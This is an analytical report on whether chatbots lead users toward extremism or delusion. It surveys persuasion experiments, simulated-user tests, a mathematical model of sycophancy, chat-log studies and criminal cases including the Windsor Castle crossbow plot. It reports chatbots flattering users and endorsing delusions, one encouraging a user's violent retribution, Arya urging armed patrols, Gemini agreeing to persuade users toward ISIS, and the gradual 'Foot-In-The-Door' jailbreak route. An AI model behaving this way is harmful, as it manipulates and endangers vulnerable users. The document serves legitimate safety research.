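Anna has to grow surer of her cause, but her objections to breaking the law and then to hurting people have to weaken until she loses them. The study also measured how sure people were of a view, and someone can move to a more extreme view without becoming any surer.

### The comparison these experiments leave out

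None of these experiments compares gradual persuasion with direct persuasion. Teng's chatbot was instructed to proceed in small steps and invite minor adjustments, but no group talked to a chatbot that argued for its full position from the start. In Hackenburg's donation experiment, participants rated the AI 12.6 points higher than the canvassers on "commitment escalation", which is close to foot-in-the-door. They also rated it higher on the questionnaire's six other persuasion techniques, so they may just have been reporting that it had convinced them.

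A proper comparison of gradual and direct persuasion would not be hard to design for a harmless conclusion, such as that a city should ban private cars. Participants would be randomly assigned to three groups. In the first, a chatbot would argue for the ban from its first message. In the second, it would start with closing one street on Sundays, then move to closing the centre at weekends, and so on up to the ban. The third group would talk about something else. The chatbots in the first two groups would have to make the same number of factual claims, because otherwise the one that made more would probably change more minds regardless of its approach. The results would have to include everyone who started, even those who quit partway through.

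An experiment with an endpoint like Anna's would succeed only if participants came away with a more favourable view of arson. Costello's corrections suggest that researchers can undo a false belief on the spot, but a participant who closes the browser early never gets the correction. The same team used mock social media posts because it wouldn't let participants publish anything in favour of a conspiracy theory. Milgram's successors stop at 150 volts for similar reasons, and a chatbot experiment that stopped at rung 3 would likewise leave the important later rungs untested.

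Consent is the other difficulty, because a gradual route works partly by the person not seeing where it leads, and telling her in advance would spoil the test. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) analyses a University of Zurich experiment on people who had not consented. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers ran 34 AI accounts on *r/ChangeMyView*, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments, some under invented identities, and adapted their arguments to each user's apparent age, gender, ethnicity and politics. The researchers told the moderators only after the experiment was over. Users and moderators objected to the secrecy, the false identities and the profiling. An experiment that led unsuspecting people toward violence in small steps would deserve much stronger objections.

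### Whether the results carry over to ordinary life

Paid participants read what the chatbot writes because the study requires it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues point out that persuasion requires a person both to receive a message and to accept it, and most laboratory studies measure only acceptance. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Joshua Kalla, who worked on both papers, doesn't think the laboratory effects are unreal. He also worked on *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in surveys of 19,145 people that leading AI models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements.

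Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the fullest sceptical case. He argues that if every campaign had access to superhuman persuaders, their influence should be visible by now. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, and they lost badly and did worse than the polls predicted. The foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject reached almost no real audience, and many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts. Tadepalli's explanation is that experiments test persuasion under the easiest conditions, with volunteers who give the chatbot their full attention and don't hold their views very strongly.

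Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The experiments found that conversation worked best, and advertisements made with AI are not conversations. Elections also depend on so many things that a party can lose heavily even if its messages helped. The argument about attention is stronger. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes it more cautiously. He accepts that the persuasion is real and lists talking someone into a cult among its possible misuses, but thinks the difficulty of getting people's attention will limit the damage for the foreseeable future.

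On the other side, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics. They also argue that an effect that persists after five to ten months can't just be participants telling researchers what they want to hear. Some experiments also involve real choices. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book to keep. When the researchers told the chatbot to steer them, 61% picked a sponsored title, far more than when it only displayed those titles. A chatbot that hid its intentions also did much better than display alone. But choosing an e-book is a low-stakes decision, and participants may not have had a view to defend.

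*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models instructed to argue for one side shifted people's political views, while ordinary informative conversations with the same models had no measurable effect. This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who shares Wei Dai's worry about well-meaning advisers, but a single chat about politics is a weak test of what years of advice might do.

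The sceptics are probably right about elections at the moment, because a campaign needs to move many people a little and most of them won't talk to it. Stepwise persuasion toward an extreme needs only a few people who will talk for a long time. Tadepalli cites a campaign, from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, whose AI texting got replies from 1.7% of the voters it contacted. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. He reads this as failure, and for a campaign it may be. But at those rates, out of a million people contacted, between 1,700 and 3,400 would spend an hour or more with a machine that had texted them unprompted. That many would be useful to a recruiter, although being willing to chat for an hour is far from being persuaded. People who seek out a chatbot themselves and talk to it for hours a day already give it the attention that the sceptics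 say is hard to get.

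## Tests with simulated users

Researchers would most like to study people who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, but an experiment that might turn them into extremists would be hard to justify. Many researchers therefore use a simulated user, a researcher or program that plays a person in a test conversation. This shows how a chatbot would answer someone like Anna, but not how the answers would affect her.

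### Ten chatbots and two analysts

In July 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, published a test of this kind, funded by the UK's AI Security Institute. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) compared ten chatbots: six general-purpose assistants, three companion apps designed to act like friends or partners, and Arya, which belongs to Gab, a social network known for its far-right users.

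Two analysts each played a user hostile to Jews, to women or to migrants. For each kind of hostility, they held separate conversations for three phases. The user is curious or aggrieved in "extremism priming", already holds extreme views in "reinforcement", and wants to act on them in "behavioural escalation". There were 180 conversations of ten exchanges each, or 1,800 answers. Every conversation opened with two fixed prompts, such as a question about why African and South Asian migrants refuse to integrate. The analysts then improvised from a loose script, pressing harder whenever a chatbot made a concession.

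They scored each answer from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk). A 4 meant that the answer clearly reinforced harmful beliefs.

| Chatbot | Average score | Answers scored 4 or 5 (of 180) | Change from first exchange to tenth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arya | 4.2 | 162 | 0.0 |
| Nomi (companion) | 2.2 | 22 | +1.5 |
| Replika (companion) | 2.2 | 6 | +0.8 |
| Gemini | 1.9 | 14 | – |
| Meta AI | 1.8 | 3 | +0.3 |
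| Character.ai (companion) | 1.6 | 5 | – |
| DeepSeek | 1.4 | 2 | +0.5 |
| ChatGPT | 1.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Grok | 1.3 | 2 | +0.1 |
| Claude | 1.1 | 0 | 0.0 |

The nine mainstream chatbots gave 54 high-risk answers out of 1,620, or one in 30. Arya alone gave 162. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, a commentary on the study, quotes Arya telling a user worried about crime by migrants to "Arm your household now" and to form a patrol of trusted white men. Dukić and colleagues nevertheless judged that none of the ten chatbots encouraged violence, and that even Arya argued for legal means. The danger came mostly from the reasons the chatbots gave. Of the 216 high-risk answers, 121 endorsed or introduced a conspiracy theory.

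Arya, the most dangerous chatbot in the study, promoted extremist ideas from the start instead of working up to them in small steps. When the simulated user was merely curious, 97% of Arya's answers actively encouraged such ideas, and its scores were as high at the first exchange as at the tenth.

The companion apps averaged 2.0 and the mainstream general-purpose chatbots 1.5. Part of that gap may come from the settings, because the analysts had configured the companions to be "edgy", loyal and free of judgement, though a lonely user might well choose the same ones.

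### Drift or harder prompts

Across the mainstream chatbots, the average score rose from 1.6 at the first exchange to 2.1 at the tenth. Nomi and Replika account for about half of that rise. In one conversation about feminism, Nomi gradually gave in and finally said, "I will no longer defend feminism."

The rise may have come from drift, with the earlier conversation making the chatbot's later answers more accommodating. Or the later prompts may have been harder, and would have drawn a risky answer even as the opening message.

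The phases give some evidence against harder prompts as the explanation. Each phase was a separate conversation, and the mainstream averages were 1.8 for priming, 1.6 for reinforcement and 1.7 for behavioural escalation, so a more extreme user didn't get riskier answers. But a prompt can be hard without being extreme. An analyst who has spent eight exchanges finding out which objections a chatbot will drop can write a mild-sounding ninth message that works much better than open hatred. Dukić and colleagues can't separate the effect of such prompts from drift, because after the two fixed prompts the analysts chose each message based on the chatbot's earlier answers.

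A simple check would be to send the tenth prompt of each conversation to a fresh copy of the same chatbot. An average near 1.6 would suggest drift, and an average near 2.1 would suggest harder prompts. This is the comparison between the gradual and direct routes, with the chatbot in Anna's place. People who try to break chatbots' safeguards already use the gradual route on purpose, and Weng and colleagues call their multi-turn method "Foot-In-The-Door".

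Dukić and colleagues also looked at which kinds of answer followed which. About 20% of mainstream answers were "uncritical validation", meaning they accepted the user's framing without challenge, but after one such answer the chance of another was 39%. Much of that increase comes from pooling very different chatbots, rather than from a chatbot settling into a habit. Nomi and Replika validated the user in more than 40% of their answers, while Claude, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Grok did so in about 6%. Even if each chatbot had a fixed rate that didn't depend on its previous answers, about 32% of uncritical validations would still follow another one, because most of them come from the same few apps.

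Other figures in this part of the study are hard to reconcile with its own counts. The strongest protective answers, which rebut the user in detail and offer resources, were reportedly followed immediately by uncritical validation 24% of the time. That would mean about 120 cases or more, yet the five chatbots that gave nine-tenths of those protective answers validated the user uncritically only 84 times in all. The text also gives a total of 48 mainstream answers that actively encouraged extremism, while the tables add up to 25. The differences between chatbots are much larger than these discrepancies, so they are safer to rely on.

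Claude's score stayed level over ten exchanges with an analyst who applied the same pressure. According to Dukić and colleagues, it was the only chatbot that consistently recognised where a conversation was heading, and it steered the user toward constructive action and people he trusted.

Other research supports the idea that a model's own views can change during a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng and colleagues questioned models about their views before and after long interactions. They reported a 55% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety, and a 27% shift in Grok 4's stated political beliefs after it had read texts from the opposing side. A stated belief is only an answer to a question, and the answer may depend on the wording. Still, if a chatbot's answers shift this easily,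 Anna can't judge how much her own views have changed by comparing them with the chatbot's. By the sixth month, both might agree with a position that neither would have taken in the first month.

Models can also drift toward caution. 404 Media describes a test in which researchers posed as a user with signs of delusion in conversations with five models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the safest, and the safer models grew more careful as the conversations went on. Grok 4.1 Fast was among the worst, although Grok 4 had been among the best in the ISD study. The different versions of Grok may explain this, but so may the different simulated users, since a chatbot that resists a bigoted user may still go along with a delusional one.

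### Where venting ends

In November 2026 the foundation that supports the Christchurch Call presented Elevate, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) that it had run on 11 chatbots. The Call began in 2019 as an agreement between governments and technology companies, after a gunman livestreamed his murder of Muslim worshippers in New Zealand.

In *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, Windeler and Rice explain how tests with simulated users work. Researchers use publicly available intelligence about extremism to write opening messages of the kind a vulnerable person might send. A panel that includes people who help others leave violent movements checks that the messages are realistic. A program then plays the user through a whole conversation, and judges score the chatbot against a list of criteria.

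In some conversations, the user is looking for information, and the test is whether the chatbot notices when it should refuse or withhold part of an answer. In others, the user airs a grievance, and the chatbot has to avoid making it more ideological. Anna at rung 2 is in the second group because she is angry about a river and has done nothing wrong.

The criteria have three parts, developed in workshops with governments, researchers, companies and civil society groups. The baseline is that a chatbot must not escalate a user ideologically, either by endorsing extreme material or by bringing it up unprompted. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) asked Mackenzie Rice, who worked on the benchmark, about the objection that many people who rant at a chatbot are just venting, and that treating them as a danger is censorship. Rice agreed that the line is disputed.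 Workshop participants disagreed about it, as did the human judges who scored the conversations. Elevate therefore counts a conversation as failed when most of the judges fail it. Rice doesn't think the boundaries are perfect yet, but considers it more dangerous not to discuss them.

A majority vote gives a disputed case a label, but people can still reasonably disagree about it, and drawing the line too early does a lot of harm. As in the earlier arson example, a chatbot that treated everyone at meetings like Anna's as a future arsonist would nearly always be wrong, and some of the people it lectured might move to a chatbot like Arya.

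The baseline criterion mostly avoids this problem, because a chatbot can sympathise with Anna about the water without agreeing that the manager deserves to suffer. The ISD analysts found that 39% of the answers that offered counterarguments or other perspectives acknowledged the user's feelings, compared with only 4% of those that actively encouraged extremism.

Elevate gives one verdict for each conversation. That suits a company that wants to know whether its chatbot is safe, but the verdict can't show whether a chatbot that failed responded badly from the start or only from the eighth exchange.

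### Chatbots told to argue for extremist causes

Elevate and the ISD study both test whether a chatbot goes along with a user. But a recruiter might instruct a chatbot to persuade someone else. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, introduces an evaluation that tests for this. It scores whether the model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. Topics range from conspiracy theories to the glorification of terrorism, and in one example Gemini tried to persuade a user to join ISIS.

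In February 2026, Kowal, Timm and colleagues repeated the test on newer models in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude almost never complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any such request, even though the researchers used no tricks to get round its safeguards. Companies can evidently train models to refuse these requests, but Google had not done so with Gemini 3 Pro.

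Gemini 3 Pro also strengthened belief in conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, so its attempts at persuasion can work on undecided people, though very few people are undecided about joining ISIS.

The requests in FAR.AI's test were also openly extreme, which probably makes them the easiest to refuse. Someone using the gradual route could ask for a petition about river pollution, then a speech about a company that ignores petitions, then reasons why the law sometimes protects the wrong people, without ever asking for arguments in favour of burning a man's house. A model that refuses every blunt request might write all three, and a school debating club might have good reasons to want them.

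### Why chatbots agree with people

Nomi abandoned feminism without being instructed to. The usual explanation is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Sycophancy comes from training, in which companies collect people's ratings of a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more of what they rated highly. People tend to rate an answer higher when it agrees with them, so the training makes the model more agreeable as well as more helpful. People also return more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, which gives companies little commercial reason to discourage sycophancy. OpenAI withdrew one version of its GPT-4o model because it had become too agreeable.

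*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether sycophancy misleads only people who are vain or careless. The simulated user is a Bayesian reasoner, who adjusts her confidence exactly as probability theory requires. She is unsure whether some claim is true, and talks to a chatbot in rounds of four steps.

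1. She voices an opinion, in proportion to her confidence. If she is 70% sure of the claim, she speaks in its favour 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two relevant facts.
3. It reports one of them. An impartial chatbot picks at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will best support the opinion she has just voiced, and may invent it.
4. She updates her belief as though the chatbot had picked at random.

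In their simulations, each fact points toward the truth with probability 0.6 and away from it with probability 0.4.

### Five true facts

Suppose Anna is 50% sure that the company knows it is poisoning people. A fact that points toward guilt has a 0.6 chance of turning up if the company is guilty and a 0.4 chance if it is innocent. Each fact like this multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The chatbot gives her five such facts in a row, all true.

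| Facts heard | Odds of guilt | Anna's confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 3 | 3.38 to 1 | 77% |
| 4 | 5.06 to 1 | 84% |
| 5 | 7.59 to 1 | 88% |

After twelve, she would be over 99% sure. She is wrong about how the facts reached her, though the facts are true and her arithmetic is correct.

If she knew that the chatbot always chose the more incriminating of two facts, she would give each report less weight. The probability that at least one of two facts points toward guilt is 0.84 if the company is guilty (1 − 0.4²) and 0.64 if it is innocent (1 − 0.6²). So each incriminating report would multiply her odds of guilt by only 1.31, and five would take her to 80%. If the chatbot chose from ten facts, it could almost always find an incriminating one whether or not the company was guilty, and five reports would leave her at 51%.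 A real chatbot has far more than ten facts to choose from.

Suppose, with the same numbers, that the company is innocent and the chatbot is truthful but always sycophantic. It finds a fact to support Anna 64% of the time when she voices suspicion and 84% of the time when she voices doubt. While she is only moderately suspicious, the replies to her doubts have more effect than the replies to her suspicions, so the conversation tends to correct her. Above about 71% confidence, she voices suspicion so often that the chatbot's selections tend to make her surer. Three unlucky facts at the beginning take her to 77%, which is high enough for a spiral to start.

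### What warnings and honesty achieve

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always put agreement first and could invent facts. Even a chatbot that was sycophantic in one answer out of ten led users to false certainty measurably more often than an impartial one. They cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50% to 70% of answers.

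They then tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts made these spirals less common, but they still became more frequent as sycophancy rose. Warning the user helped more. A warned user tries to work out both how sycophantic the chatbot is and whether the claim is true. She did worse than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of its answers were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was so obvious that she began to discount what it told her. A small risk remained even with both remedies. The truthful chatbot misled warned users more often than the one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect than invention.

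The result for the warned user is more important. The word "ideal" in the paper's title is too generous for the unwarned user, who reasons perfectly but from the false assumption that nobody is choosing what she hears. Most people know that a salesman chooses what to tell them, and many know that a chatbot does too. The extra risk for the warned user is small, but Chandra and colleagues point out that a small risk adds up across a billion users.

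The model shows that someone can move a long way from their original view through steps that are each reasonable, without anyone planning the outcome. The chatbot only agrees with whatever the user said last. But the simulated user has no other source of information. Anna's friends, a newspaper or a second opinion would add facts that the chatbot had not chosen, and she is unlikely to go 100 rounds without them unless she has already cut herself off.

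The simulated user also starts at 50%, undecided about the endpoint rather than opposed to it. Chandra and colleagues report that spirals become rarer when the user starts out leaning toward the truth. Someone who gave the false claim a 1% chance would need to see 23 more misleading facts than corrective ones to become 99% sure of it. The model also tests only a factual claim. It includes nothing like Anna's belief that burning people is wrong, which no selection of facts about the river directly contradicts.

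### Simulated people and real ones

No real person's belief changed in any of these tests. The ISD analysts presumably kept their original opinions, and the Bayesian model represents its user with a formula. The simulations are evidence about people only if simulated users respond roughly as people do.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) checked this in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*. They had GPT-5 argue with real participants about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid", and asked participants for a rating from 0 to 100 after every message. About half of the participants barely changed their ratings. The rest changed them a lot in the first exchanges, then drifted part of the way back. Neither pattern looks like the steady climb in the table of Anna's five facts. However, the chatbot argued against each participant's view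 from its first message, and most conversations lasted only four exchanges, so the study tested direct persuasion rather than gradual persuasion.

Moore and colleagues then replaced the participants with AI models. An AI judge rated how human the conversations and belief changes looked, on a scale from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80, and an ordinary model told to play a person scored about 65. A model that kept an explicit record of several connected beliefs and updated them after each message scored 81. The ordinary model was also too easily swayed by a crude persuader, and the choice of simulated user changed which AI persuader performed best. Having one AI model judge how human another looks is a weak test, but the results are a reason for caution about any benchmark in which a program plays the user. That includes Elevate, whose expert panel is there partly to catch this kind of problem.

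The ISD study avoids the problem by using human analysts, but they don't behave like ordinary users either. They looked for weak points and continued for ten exchanges whatever the chatbot answered, while a real user who felt lectured might have quit after two, so the study may overstate the risk. It may also understate it, because ten exchanges take a few minutes, while a real user could confide in the same chatbot every evening for a year, and some companion apps keep a memory of their users between conversations.

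## Records of real conversations and criminal cases

Browsing histories, saved chats and evidence from criminal trials record what real users did, which tests with simulated users can't do. In these records, a machine leads if it moves someone to a belief or plan they didn't bring with them, and follows if it affirms what they already think or want. A person may also merely use it as a tool, as a burglar uses a street map. Stepwise persuasion requires leading, but a chatbot that only follows can still make someone far more certain, as the Bayesian model of sycophancy showed.

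### YouTube's rabbit holes

Critics accused YouTube of leading people to extremes before anyone accused chatbots of it. The site recommends another video with each one it plays, and *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022) cites an estimate that 70% of what people watch comes from these recommendations. In the "rabbit hole" story, each recommended video is slightly more extreme than the last, so someone who starts with the news ends up watching white supremacists.

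That paper tested YouTube's recommendations with 100,000 automated accounts, each of which watched videos of a particular political slant. The recommendations became more radical, especially for right-leaning accounts. But an automated account watches whatever its programmer chooses, so the result doesn't show whether people follow such recommendations.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos*, a 2022 study of real people's browsing, found that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels, and did so mainly to people who already subscribed to such channels. People who weren't already watching such a channel had a negligible chance of following a recommendation to one. Viewers usually arrived through their own subscriptions or through links on other sites. However, the data came from 2020, after YouTube had changed its system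 to recommend less borderline material, so they don't show whether the earlier system led people to extremist videos.

Browsing records also make it hard to separate the recommendation system's influence from the viewer's taste, because watching extreme videos leads the system to recommend more of them. *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* describes an analysis of more than 300,000 users in which a significant share moved from moderate to extreme videos, but the analysis couldn't show why.

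Experiments can avoid this problem. In 2025, Naijia Liu, Matthew Baum and colleagues reported four experiments with nearly 9,000 participants on a site that looked like YouTube and played real YouTube videos. They slanted some participants' recommendations and found little effect on policy views. The sessions were short and covered ordinary questions such as gun control, so the experiments could have missed a slow drift over months.

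On this evidence, YouTube has mostly recommended extremist videos to viewers who already held extremist views. That is some reason to doubt alarming stories about chatbots, but the comparison is loose, because a chatbot can write new material and answer a user's objections, while YouTube can only recommend videos that other people have made.

### Nineteen people who were harmed

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One person's log contained more than 121,000 messages over 583 days. An AI model labelled every message for 28 features, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The model's label matched the one most human reviewers chose 78% of the time.

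Markers of sycophancy appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. A chart in the same paper shows more than 70%, possibly because it gives each participant equal weight. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had some grand significance. In 36.3%, they restated what the user had just said, which also counted as sycophancy, although good therapists do this too. The overall figure isn't far above the estimate that Chandra and colleagues cite for leading models in general. The definitions differ, but the chatbots these 19 people used may have been no more flattering than usual.

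Users expressed violent thoughts about others in 82 messages. The chatbot encouraged these thoughts within its next few messages in a third of cases and discouraged them in only 16.7%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this looks like a mistake because it matches the figure for discouragement. One user believed that an AI company had killed his chatbot girlfriend and wrote that he would kill its employees. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then, if he still wanted retribution, take it with her beside him. The sample is small, and one very distressed person could account for many of the 82 messages.

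One spiral began with a request for career advice. Over time, the chatbot became the main place where the user worked through personal matters, and the conversations came to focus heavily on spirituality and romance, with repeated references to divinity and a goddess. Soon afterwards, the user began planning a wedding with one of the characters the chatbot was playing. Someone seeking career advice would presumably reject the idea of marrying a chatbot character, so the user seems to have reached it gradually. But the order of events doesn't establish whether the chatbot led the user there or the user's loneliness or illness grew by itself.

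Whether the chatbot or the user led seems to have varied. One user came to believe in a method of seeing the future based on the chatbot's mistaken explanation of physics, and decided to tell space agencies about it. Another tested a belief that AI is sentient by showing the chatbot articles and the opinions of acquaintances. The chatbot dismissed them and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having found something that others had "worked very hard to suppress". In these two cases the chatbot led at least part of the way. A third user pasted in a large amount of text about AI consciousness, so some of that material came from the user.

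Affection was common in the logs. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. This fits the attachment version of the claim, but people who enjoy a conversation may both flirt more and stay longer.

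All of this evidence comes from people who were harmed. The researchers recruited them through advertisements, a support group for people harmed by AI, and journalists who had written about their cases. They also removed logs with no evidence of delusion. Like the life histories of terrorists, the logs therefore can't show how many people have had similar conversations and come to no harm.

### Who kept the delusions going

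Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 users, apparently the same people, to study who influenced whom. In their statistical model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later messages more likely to do so, and this effect fades with every turn. They estimated its strength and how fast it fades separately for the user's effect on the chatbot, the chatbot's effect on the user, and each party's effect on its own later messages.

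Users had a much stronger immediate effect on the chatbot than it had on them. By the model's estimates for a typical participant, the chance that the chatbot's reply would endorse a delusion could rise from about 7% to about 96% after a delusional message from the user. The chance that the user's next message would endorse a delusion could rise from about 5% to about 15% after a delusional message from the chatbot. But the user's effect faded almost twice as fast, and after about two turns the chatbot's effect was larger.

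The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longest, taking two and a half turns to fall by half. Once it had endorsed a delusion, it tended to stay consistent with what it had written. Companies that work only on sycophancy could miss this, because a chatbot might stop flattering its user but keep defending its own earlier mistake. Mehta and colleagues recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after a bad answer, as well as whether it avoids giving one.

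So users mostly started the delusional passages and chatbots prolonged them, which means the chatbots both followed and led. The model can't establish cause. If someone slept badly for a week and grew more deluded each night, both sides of the conversation would become more delusional, and some of that would look like the chatbot's influence. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the experiment needed to settle the question would be unethical.

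### How often it happens

A sample of ordinary conversations gives some idea of how rare these cases are. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025.

| What the classifier found | Share of conversations | Roughly |
| --- | --- | --- |
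| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user regretted an action the AI had scripted or coached | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at the low rate they found, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for at least one of the harms the study measured, compared with under 1% of those about software.

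In most conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, the problem grew as the conversation went on. The user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user built on the answer. In one group of conversations, users moved from initial suspicions to elaborate stories of surveillance by relatives, colleagues and intelligence agencies, while Claude wrote things like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Claude usually endorsed a false belief the user had brought and seldom invented one, but by the end the belief had become much larger.

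On moral questions, by contrast, the risk mostly stayed level through the conversation. Users often asked Claude who was right in a quarrel or whether a partner was abusive, and usually accepted its verdict, but they asked for one verdict after another about the same situation without moving toward anything more extreme. This is only weak evidence against the argument version of the claim, because the classifier assessed one conversation at a time, and Anna's concessions would be spread over two years of conversations.

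Among conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for harm also got more approval than average. They became more common in the feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, although the mix of people leaving feedback may have changed.

The figures are probably too low for this report's purposes. The researchers excluded conversations in which the user had malicious intentions, so anyone openly planning an attack is missing. The figures also miss users who never revealed a new belief to Claude. Claude had the lowest risk score of the ten chatbots in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests, so its figures are a poor guide to companion apps or Gab's Arya.

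Counting conversations also doesn't give the number of people affected, since one person may have hundreds. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people. Many would have been ill anyway, and the estimate can't show how many became worse because of ChatGPT.

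### The man who wanted to kill the Queen

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of that month talking to Sarai, a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. They exchanged more than 5,000 messages, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out the order of events.

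| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | Chail visits Amritsar, where British troops massacred Indian civilians in 1919 |
| Early 2021 | He forms a plan to kill the Queen, mainly to avenge the massacre |
| February to April 2021 | He applies for police and military jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family |
| 9 November | He buys the crossbow |
| 2 December | He joins Replika and creates Sarai |
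| 5 December | He tells Sarai he is an assassin and asks whether it still loves him |
| 11 December | He says he will probably die, and Sarai answers that his purpose is to live |
| 17 December | He tells Sarai that his purpose is to assassinate the Queen |
| 22 December | He asks whether he could act sooner than planned, and Sarai reassures him |
| 24 December | Sarai says it would never let him die, but agrees that they will be united in death |

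Press reports of the hearing add that Sarai said it was impressed when he called himself an assassin, and called his purpose "very wise".

The chatbot did not lead Chail to the plan. According to Gizmodo, prosecutors claimed that he hadn't decided to act until he told Sarai about it. That is hard to believe, because by the judge's account he bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard found that Chail had conceived the idea earlier in 2021, before he became psychotic. Chail's own journal dated it to his school days, but he may have rewritten parts of the journal to suit his story.

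The chatbot may have helped to keep Chail committed to his plan. Two of the three psychiatrists who gave evidence commented on this. One, who treated him at Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital, thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought that its supportive programming might have reinforced his intentions. Chail also told the first psychiatrist that being united with Sarai after death had been quite a big motive. If so, in three weeks the chatbot had given him an extra reason to carry out a plan that he expected would kill him.

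But it also seems to have helped stop him. Chail told police that as he hid in the grounds, he remembered Sarai saying that his purpose was to live, and then decided to approach an officer. Hilliard accepted this. An app built to be supportive will tend to support whatever its user brings up, including a wish to kill and any doubts about it, so which message Chail remembered that day was partly luck.

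Hilliard sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, to begin in hospital.

### Attacks since 2025

Chail used a companion app, but more recent attackers have mostly used general-purpose assistants. The public record is limited, and several claims come from lawsuits or police statements made before any trial. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes three of the cases below.

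| Case | Reported chatbot use | Status of the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explosion in Las Vegas, January 2025 | The attacker asked ChatGPT practical questions | Investigators found the logs |
| Shooting at Florida State University, April 2025 | The accused consulted ChatGPT beforehand | Lawyers for a victim's family allege it |
| Stabbing of three girls at a Finnish school, May 2025 | A 16-year-old spent months refining a manifesto and a plan | Researchers' analysis of the case |
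| Shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | ChatGPT helped the 18-year-old attacker | The family of a wounded child alleges it in a lawsuit |
| Suspected plot in Montreal, August 2026 | A teenager used AI in possible planning | Police allege it |

The Las Vegas attacker seems to have used the chatbot only in place of a search engine. The Montreal allegation, if true, also concerns planning. The Finnish case is harder to classify. Someone who asks for help with a manifesto already has views, but months of help in expressing them more persuasively could have made him surer of them. A chatbot that polishes such a text without objecting is at least following the user's lead.

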